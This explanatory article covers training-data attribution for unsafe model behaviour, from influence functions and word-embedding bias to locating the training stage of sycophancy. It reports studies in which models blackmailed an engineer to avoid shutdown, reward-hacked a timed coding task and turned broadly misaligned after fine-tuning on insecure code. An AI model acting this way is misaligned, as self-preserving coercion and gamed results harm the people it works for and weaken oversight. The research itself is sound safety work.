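# Training-data attribution as a tool for understanding and fixing unsafe model behavior

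## What it means to trace a behavior to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Developers usually use it when a language model behaves badly, such as by flattering its users or giving reckless medical advice, and they want to know which data to change. They can rarely tell from the model's answers alone, since the same bad answer could come from one careless batch of examples or from a pattern spread across millions of web pages.

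### The stages of training and their data

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own kind of data. Most publish little about that data, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with the data from every stage.

In pretraining, Olmo 3 learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, drawn largely from the web and scientific papers. Mid-training continues this on a smaller mix of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question answering, to which the developers deliberately add instructions and written-out reasoning. After a short stage for long documents, further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with responses for the model to imitate. Preference tuning,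 which Olmo 3 does by direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected. Reinforcement learning uses prompts and a way of scoring the answers the model generates.

Some training stages take far more compute than others. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, and roughly 47 of those days went to the stages before SFT. A developer who suspects the SFT data can rerun that stage, but checking a suspicion about pretraining text takes far more compute.

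Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model's own behavior determines what data it sees next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that removing one experience may change what data the learner goes on to collect, so the effect of the removal includes everything that changes afterwards.

### The counterfactual, and a formula for it

The standard definition of a training example's contribution to a behavior is counterfactual. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's predictions would change if the example had been absent from training. Under this definition, an example that looks just like the bad output may have made no difference to it.

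Applying the definition literally would mean removing each example in the dataset in turn, retraining the model without it and measuring the change. This takes too much computation for a large model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) divides the alternatives into methods that retrain on subsets of the data and generalize from the results, and methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. For both, the developer must first express the target behavior as a number, φ, that depends on the model's weights. For sycophancy, φ could be the probability that the model gives to a chosen set of flattering replies. Gradient methods also require φ to vary smoothly with the weights.

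The best-known gradient method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into deep learning from robust statistics:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The rightmost term, ∇ℓ, is the gradient of the loss on the training example. The loss, ℓ, is high when the model fits the example badly, and the gradient lists how fast it rises as each of the model's weights increases. Training lowers the loss, so extra emphasis on the example pushes the weights against this gradient, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in those where the other examples tightly constrain the weights. ∇φ is the gradient of the behavior,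 and ᵀ means multiplying it entry by entry with the change in the weights and adding up the products. A positive result means that giving the example more weight in training would strengthen the behavior. Deleting one of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect of deletion is −influence/n.

A model with a single weight shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, and the model is one number θ, chosen to minimize the average of ½(θ − z)² over the five data points z. The best θ is the mean, 2. If the behavior φ is θ itself, then ∇φ = 1. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H = 1. At θ = 2, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4. The influence of the 6 is therefore 4, and the formula predicts that deleting it will change θ by −4/5 = −0.8. The actual change is −1.0, because the remaining points are all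 1 and their mean is 1.

The two numbers differ because the formula extrapolates. It takes the rate at which the estimate changes when the 6 first begins to lose weight, and assumes that rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero. But the 6 also helps hold the estimate in place, so the estimate becomes easier to move as the 6 loses weight. When the loss is summed over the points, all five give a curvature of 5, and the four left after deletion give a curvature of 4. The formula divides the push of −4 by 5, while true deletion divides it by 4.

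In this toy case, the error depends only on the fraction of the data removed. If that fraction is α, the real change is the predicted change divided by 1 − α. The predictions therefore rank deletions of equal size correctly, even though they are too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, then deleted each group and retrained. The predictions were usually smaller than the true effects, sometimes much smaller, but their rank correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed counterexamples, so good ranking is not guaranteed, and the models they tested were logistic regressions, which have a single best solution.

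The influence-function formula assumes that a model has a single optimum and that training reaches it. Large neural networks don't have a single optimum, and their training stops well before reaching any. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the formula to models of up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian known as EK-FAC. They concede that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. Their scores estimate how the weights would shift in response to a change in the training data if they had to stay close to their trained values. The scores could therefore miss an example that mattered because it sent training down a different path early on. A ranking of examples by influence is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested by retraining.

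### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Many of the experiments study a fault whose cause the researchers planted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

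The training data does not have to be code. Wang and colleagues got the same result from wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, but not from correct advice on those subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance tips. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work.

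Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model much less aligned, though part of the drop can come from fine-tuning itself. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then had GPT-4o grade their answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after insecure code but scored 93.6 after secure code. Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 93.1 to 61.0 after insecure code and to 82.1 after secure code, about a third of that drop.

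This fault is useful for testing attribution because researchers know which examples caused it and can check whether a method finds them. A search for text that resembles the bad answers would miss those examples, since a flawed Python function doesn't look like praise for Nazis. But this problem is probably easier than the ones developers will face, because the bad data are all in one small, late stage of training and share a single flaw.

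### From a ranking to a retraining test

The procedure that most of this work follows has five steps.

1. Define the behavior as a number. In practice this usually means a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, a language model that scores the responses against a written rubric.
2. Locate the stage. Measure that number on copies of the model saved between stages, and see where it jumps.
3. Rank the examples from that stage, by influence or by something cheaper, such as their fit with a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a character trait.
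4. Change the data, by deleting, rewriting or adding examples.
5. Train the stage again on the changed data and measure the behavior once more.

The last step needs a random-removal baseline, which is the same retraining after deleting an equal number of examples at random, because deleting data has effects whichever examples are removed. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Retraining without the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the rate to 12.2%, but most of that reduction also appeared when they deleted 6,000 examples at random, which lowered the rate to 13.9%.

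Training is also partly random. The starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples vary between runs, so two models trained on identical data will differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines attribution as predicting how a change in the data alters the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In practice, this means retraining with several random seeds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 12 seeds for each condition. Fine-tuning a model on bad career advice gave it a misalignment rate of about 45%. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate to about 40%, while leaving out a random fifth barely changed it. With only one run per condition, a five-percentage-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

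If the developer uses the same prompts to rank the examples and to grade the retrained model, a good grade may only mean that the model improved on those prompts. Paulo and colleagues checked for this by ranking with half of their prompts and testing on the full set, and the results held up. Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that standard questions can miss misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and the models gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. A filter that catches most of the bad examples also leaves a small share of them mixed with ordinary data, so the held-out prompts should include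 some that resemble the suspect data.

A retrained model can also lose an unwanted behavior because it has lost abilities in general. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, fine-tuning on the filtered data barely changed the model, which scored like the untuned one on every behavior. This made it look as if filtering had removed the model's tendency to bring up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. Running a standard knowledge test alongside the behavioral one can catch the more obvious cases. Costa and Vicente used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found no detectable loss of accuracy in their misaligned models.

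### The case for working on the data, and the main doubt

There are easier ways to fix a misbehaving model than tracing the behavior to its training data. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared. But such fixes can be incomplete, which is the best reason to look for the original cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the insecure code. Finding and changing the responsible data addresses the cause, and a developer can do it before releasing the model.

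Removing harmful text before training matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can fine-tune away a learned refusal. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on text with hazardous biology filtered out. Even after the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers on biological risk, these models did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than unfiltered ones. The filter selected text by subject, without using attribution, so the result supports early filtering but leaves open whether an attribution ranking can find the text to remove when the fault is a trait like deceit.

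The main doubt is whether a small set of responsible examples exists. In pretraining data, Grosse and colleagues found influence "spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a handful". Redundancy adds to the problem. If a thousand examples all encourage the same behavior and a fraction of them would be enough to produce it, deleting any one changes nothing, so each scores near zero under the counterfactual definition. Paulo and colleagues saw something close to this with bad career advice. A random 5% of the dataset, some 300 examples, made the model about as misaligned as all 5,900 did, so a developer could delete nine-tenths of the data at random and see no improvement.

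The data responsible for an unsafe behavior can also look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. Rosser and Lee tried to remove everyday assistant habits from an Olmo 3 model by deleting the top-ranked examples. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random.

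## Tracing social bias in word embeddings and language models

Social bias in word embeddings is a small case in which researchers can check the whole attribution procedure, because embeddings take little computation to train. Researchers can predict how deleting some documents would change a stereotype, then delete the documents, retrain the embedding and compare the result with the prediction. Language models pick up similar stereotypes, but the evidence about where they come from is less complete.

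### Word embeddings and the Word Embedding Association Test

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, typically a list of 100 to 500 numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and the differences between vectors capture relations such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that an embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

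Caliskan and colleagues put a number on such stereotypes in 2017 with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two lists of target words, such as science words S and arts words T, and two lists of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. Each target word c gets a score for how much closer it lies to the male words than to the female ones:

g(c) = (mean of cos(c, a) over A) − (mean of cos(c, b) over B)

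The cosine of two vectors, cos, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The WEAT effect size compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / (standard deviation of g over S and T together)

Suppose each target list has two words, and the attribute lists contain only "he" and "she".

| Target word | cos with "he" | cos with "she" | g |
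|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| chemistry | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| poetry | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| dance | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The science words average 0.2, which means they lean male, and the arts words average −0.2, which means they lean female. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.26. Dividing the 0.4 difference between the averages by the unrounded standard deviation gives an effect size of 1.55.

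Because of the division, the effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, regardless of how large the associations are. If every g in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.55. With eight words in each target list, the largest possible effect size is about 1.94.

### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each document in a corpus adds to the WEAT score. They worked with GloVe, which builds an embedding from a table of counts. The entry Xᵢⱼ is a weighted count of how often word j occurs near word i, which in their setup meant within eight words. GloVe looks for the vectors that minimize

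Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, uⱼ is a second vector for word j as a neighbor, bᵢ and cⱼ are offsets, and f gives common pairs more weight. The more often two words occur together, the larger the dot product of their vectors must be.

The table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents. Deleting an astronomer's obituary subtracts its counts from that sum, which slightly lowers the entry for "astronomy" and "he."

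The hard part is working out how the vectors respond. A full influence function needs the Hessian over all of GloVe's parameters, and for the larger of the two corpora that matrix would have had about 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues got around this by letting only the w vectors move and holding u, b and c at their trained values. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's row of counts, and the Hessian splits into one small block per word. The new vector is

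w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [∇L(X̃ᵢ) − ∇L(Xᵢ)]

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, Hᵢ is the block for word i, L is the loss on its row, and Xᵢ and X̃ᵢ are the row before and after the deletion. This is the influence function again, except that the training example changes slightly instead of disappearing. Finally, they computed the WEAT score with the old and the new vectors and took the difference. Only the test's own words need new vectors, and only if they occur in the document, so the researchers could do this for every document.

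### Checking the predictions by retraining

The two corpora were 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia (17 million words) and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 (976 million words). On the test comparing how science and arts words associate with male and female words, the Wikipedia embedding scored 0.96 and the *Times* embedding 1.14. A second test measured a bias few people would object to, the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones.

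Brunet and colleagues could not test their predictions on single documents, because removing one usually changes the WEAT score by less than the score varies between training runs. Instead, they chose sets of 10 to 10,000 documents with the largest predicted effects in either direction and trained five new embeddings without each set. Predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with an r² between 0.986 and 0.997 across both corpora and both tests. When removing a set reversed the bias, the predictions underestimated the change but still ranked the sets correctly, much as Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression.

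Deleting random sets of documents changed the score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% threshold. Deleting targeted sets did so in 38 of 40 cases.

The researchers also tried a ranking method that takes less computation. It recomputes the WEAT score from co-occurrence statistics, without an embedding. The table shows how the science–arts score in the Wikipedia embedding changed after they removed the articles each method ranked as raising bias the most.

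| Articles removed | Ranked by co-occurrence statistics | Ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the bias reversed. In the *Times* corpus, removing only 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total, was enough to do this. Removing 10,000 also lowered the bias score from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, an embedding method that was not used to rank the articles. The embeddings still solved analogies about as well as before.

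Most of the top-ranked *Times* articles make intuitive sense. An obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory, raised the bias most. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" lowered it more than any other article except a report on hormone therapy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for "he" near "physics" would have missed them.

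### Doubts about the score

Brunet and colleagues found that rare words partly explain why suspiciously few articles can reverse a stereotype. Many of the top articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is easier to move because it depends on few occurrences, yet the word counts as much in the average as a common one. In the small example above, moving only "physics" from 0.3 to −0.3 would cut the effect size from 1.55 to 0.52.

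WEAT has other weaknesses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm that a stereotype exists but can't show that none does, so a low score doesn't prove that an embedding is unbiased. The *Times* deletions illustrate this. They moved the score from positive to negative, so it must have passed through zero while more than 99.9% of the articles were still in the corpus.

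Brunet and colleagues found that the deletions also produced the expected shifts in word2vec and on a separate measure of gender bias, which places the science and arts words along a male–female axis. The effect is therefore unlikely to be purely an artifact of GloVe, but both checks used the same word lists.

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020) showed in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* that influence functions also apply when the target behavior is unrelated to the training objective. They applied them to a neural word embedding trained on Wikipedia edits, and one of their targets was a WEAT for race and pleasantness. However, their comparison with leave-one-out retraining used a synthetic clustering problem rather than the word embedding.

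A more basic worry is that associations between vectors may be a poor guide to what a system does. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which scores based on these associations did not correlate strongly with bias in practical tasks. Studies of language models can avoid this problem by measuring bias in the text or answers a model produces.

### Correlations between training text and model output

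Thaler and colleagues compared the output of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, with its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. They then generated more than 3 million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and recorded the gender of the person described.

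The model reproduced the gender skews in its training data and exaggerated them. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even gender split in the training text (roughly 75:25) and 35 points away in the model's output (roughly 85:15). Some of the difference may come from the counting method, which used individual words for the training text but whole responses for the output, and excluded responses that mentioned both genders.

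After supervised fine-tuning, the average distance fell to 21 points, and after preference tuning the model over-represented women in most occupations. The data used in these later stages are a plausible cause. In the preference data, the gender imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. But the base model completed sentences while the tuned models answered questions, so the prompts may explain part of the change. Stereotypes also persisted, as jobs associated with men still had comparatively few women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also reports that later training makes models describe women more often across occupations, while the base model's stereotypes persist.

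None of this shows that the counted sentences caused the behavior. Text about nurses differs from text about carpenters in many ways besides its pronouns, and a model could learn the stereotype from any of them. Comparing models trained on different corpora has the same weakness. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on Wikipedia or on CC-100, a collection of web text. "Teacher" had a masculine association in Wikipedia and a feminine one in CC-100, and the researchers suspected that such differences explained the biases they saw. But the corpora also differ in style, subject and quality.

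### Changing the text and training again

A retraining test can change one property of the training text and keep the rest the same. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open models whose developers saved many checkpoints and recorded the exact order of the training data. They reran the last 7% of pretraining for four models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

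They measured the result with WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to link the pronoun to an occupation, and a biased model does better when the answer fits the stereotype. The preference for stereotyped answers fell at every model size, and in the largest model it reversed. Scores on a general language test fell only slightly. This is good evidence that pronoun frequencies affect the bias, but the intervention is not a good way to build a balanced model, since it removes "he" from the last stretch of training.

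In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked WinoBias sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other, then found the pretraining documents that mentioned those occupations. They swapped the stereotyped pronouns for those of the opposite gender only in these documents and repeated a short stretch of early pretraining. The bias shrank in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. They measured it right after the altered stretch, so it is unknown whether the reduction would last through the rest of pretraining.

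The same researchers found that training twice from the same checkpoint on the same data in the same order gave different results, which they attributed to how training is split across processors. They therefore ran the original and altered versions three times each. They also warn that pronouns near occupations are not the only cause of the bias.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. The flipped copies clearly held back the growth of bias, while the random ones reduced it only slightly.

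The control matters because weaker language models tend to look less biased. Across 16 standard models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and measured bias. Both of their altered corpora slowed the model's learning by a similar amount, so weaker language ability alone can't explain the advantage of the flipped copies.

### Influence rankings for language models

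These experiments chose their documents by simple rules about words. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) tested whether attribution methods could identify which of eight pretraining corpora contributed most to biased text. The ground truth came from retraining a 125-million-parameter model without each corpus in turn, for the same number of training steps.

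UnTrac makes the finished model unlearn one corpus by training it to raise its loss on that corpus, then measures how much less likely the biased sentences have become. UnTrac-Inv, a variant that needs less computation, unlearns the biased sentences and checks which corpora the model now predicts worse. With corpora of equal size, the estimates for WinoBias correlated with the retraining results at 0.74 for UnTrac, 0.81 for UnTrac-Inv and 0.56 for the better of two influence-function methods. With unequal sizes, the figures were 0.52, 0.28 and 0.58, so neither unlearning method kept its advantage.

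Those correlations are based on only eight corpora. More importantly, the retraining showed that the corpora did not differ much in their true influence on WinoBias. Gender stereotypes seem to come from novels, news and web pages alike, so there is little difference between sources to rank. For machine-written abuse of minority groups, however, a web-page corpus and a book corpus clearly had more influence than the others.

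This supports the doubt that a small set of examples is responsible for gender stereotypes. Even in the *Times* corpus, Brunet and colleagues predicted a very small effect for the vast majority of articles, and the articles with the largest predicted effects were mostly obituaries and science news. But a developer may not need such a set. Deleting a few articles with large effects can offset a bias that all the others share, and a rule such as swapping the pronouns near certain occupations can address a diffuse cause without ranking any articles.

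It is less clear whether influence scores can pick out the right individual documents in pretraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with grammatical patterns and facts in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence that contained the pattern or fact, retrained the model to check whether it had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences, and then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often did not contain the pattern or fact itself, much like the *Times* articles that had only synonyms of the test words.

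Their design could carry over to stereotypes. They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, which should cancel out whatever the two have in common. WinoBias sentences already come in such pairs, differing only in the pronoun. For fine-tuning, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) sets up an easier test, using attribution to find 150 gender-biased biographies mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones.

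### The risk of erasing a group

Deleting documents to reduce a stereotype can also remove a model's knowledge of the people concerned. Cutting a few obituaries of male astronomers from the *Times* loses little information about men, but some groups appear so rarely that little text about them can be deleted safely. In the corpus that Trhlik and colleagues used, male terms make up 2.07% of the words (about 2 million), Muslim-related terms 0.007% (about 7,000), and Jewish-related terms 0.008%.

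Nadkarni and colleagues found a similar problem with facts. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, one might replace every document that mentions both names. For facts of this kind, doing so lowered accuracy but left it well above that of a simple guess. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents in the batch. If stereotypes behave like facts in this respect, deleting enough documents to remove one completely would also remove most of the corpus's text about the group. Deletion on this scale also changes the mix of subjects and the frequency of other words, which makes the result harder to interpret.

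Swapping words or adding flipped copies avoids the loss, and the experiments with pronouns suggest that it works for gender. The case is weaker for race and religion. Trhlik and colleagues continued training finished models on text with swapped terms and found that swapping racial terms reduced bias less than swapping gendered ones. The names of ethnic groups and religions don't come in pairs the way English pronouns do. Swaps can also make true sentences false. For example, exchanging "Catholic" and "Muslim" throughout an encyclopedia would make it describe the Pope as Muslim.

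## Finding the training stage at which the behavior was learned

The experiments on stereotypes mostly assumed that the behavior came from pretraining text. Researchers disagree about which stage causes sycophancy or blackmail, so a developer should settle that before ranking any examples. An attribution method ranks whatever data it is given, even if the behavior was learned at another stage. If sycophancy came from pretraining, removing the top-ranked 1% of SFT examples will probably do little to reduce it. If it came from a reward signal, there may be no fixed example to find, because the model writes the responses itself during reinforcement learning.

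Finding the stage is easier than finding the individual training examples responsible. It requires only saved copies of the model and a test to run on each, with no gradients and often no retraining.

### Turning a behavior into a number

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked how fine-tuning changes the opinions a model expresses, using 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, because sampled answers vary. GPT-4o judged each answer, assigning probabilities that it was supportive, opposed or neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic to get three numbers they could track through training. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found 92% agreement.

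The rubric matters as much as the judge, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and a test that counts all agreement will overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that first gives the user's claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 examples (92%).

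An error rate of 8% sounds small, but it can swamp a rare behavior. Suppose a judge catches a share t of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the true rate of bad responses is r, then

measured rate = t·r + f·(1 − r)

With a true-positive rate of t = 0.9, a false-positive rate of f = 0.05 and a true rate of the behavior of 1%, the measured rate is 5.85%, and most of the flagged responses are false alarms. If the next training stage raises the true rate to 11%, the measured rate rises to 14.35%. The jump still appears at the right stage, but it measures 8.5 percentage points instead of 10 because constant error rates multiply every difference between stages by t − f, which is 0.85 here.

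Errors that vary between stages do more harm, since they can create a false jump. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, had to correct existing misalignment tests that counted gibberish, confusion and misread questions as misaligned. Models produce a lot of malformed text right after pretraining, so an uncorrected test could make the next stage appear to fix misalignment.

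### Comparing checkpoints

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small models with published training recipes, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, using the checkpoint, or copy of the model, saved after each training stage. Each checkpoint took three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question for a wrong one after the answer is disputed. In the Perez test, the model reads a description of a user's background and beliefs, then chooses which of two positions it supports. A score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT grades personal advice for sycophantic habits such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful premises.

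The table gives the sycophancy rates for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in percent.

| Test | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Perez | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The training stage responsible for sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is defined. Flattering advice appears mainly during supervised fine-tuning, while agreement with the user's opinions increases most during reinforcement learning. Models abandon correct answers most often before any assistant training. Preference tuning, which researchers most often blame, raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

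Skipping a checkpoint can reverse the conclusion about a training stage's effect. Yang and colleagues measured SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on SycEval as 65.9% after pretraining, 24.5% after mid-training, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the rate, but comparing only the pretraining and SFT checkpoints would suggest that SFT made the model less sycophantic.

Even an accurately located jump in the behavior shows only the effect of one dataset, and the same kind of training on other data might have a different effect. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on two popular SFT datasets. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed the neutral share and raised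 support for immigration by 15 points. Preference tuning with DPO then changed the opinions in the model's answers much less. The researchers think this is because the accepted and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions, which gives the model little to learn from. Preference tuning did change the opinions when they built pairs of answers that clearly differed in opinion.

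### The Gemini experiment

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a post from June 2026, describes a coarser comparison on two commercial models. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, ran SFT on Gemini's own data mix, and did no further training. It then gave these models and the released ones the same tests. The released models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, so any large effect of those stages should show up as a difference in scores.

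In tests using ethical dilemmas, a judge recorded how often the model chose wrongly and how often it seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Other prompts tested whether the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests or refused harmless requests that looked harmful. A coding task measured reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model had to optimize a solution to an algorithmic problem, which was timed by a script it couldn't edit, and the judge looked for cheating. The team also used 50,000 anonymized user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers, but warned that many of the behaviors its judges flagged on these prompts were probably false alarms.

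The SFT-only and released models had scores that were "remarkably similar across evals". The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT. The team charted the scores with 95% confidence intervals, so the comparison can rule out large effects of training after SFT more confidently than small ones. The result surprised the team, which cautioned that it might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

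Readers of the post pointed out that the team reported no scores for the pretraining-only models, so the experiment can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. Google's reinforcement learning may also do unusually little for safety, in which case the finding reflects Google's training more than reinforcement learning in general. Another reader asked whether "SFT" included training on responses written by other models. This matters because a trait can pass from the model that writes the responses to the model trained on them, as Google DeepMind found in a follow-up.

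In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behavior by accident. Training for other skills might have generalized badly. Or safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, might never have covered situations in which the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text.

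The researchers favor the gap in safety training as the explanation for the blackmail. When they trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations, the blackmail rate was 19% instead of 65%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because training at one stage can fix a fault that arose at another. They also followed versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and alignment improved even in the version without the extra documents. This is fair evidence that the safety rewards did not cause the behavior, but weaker evidence about training for other skills, since the run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness.

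### Cases where feedback or reward was the likely source

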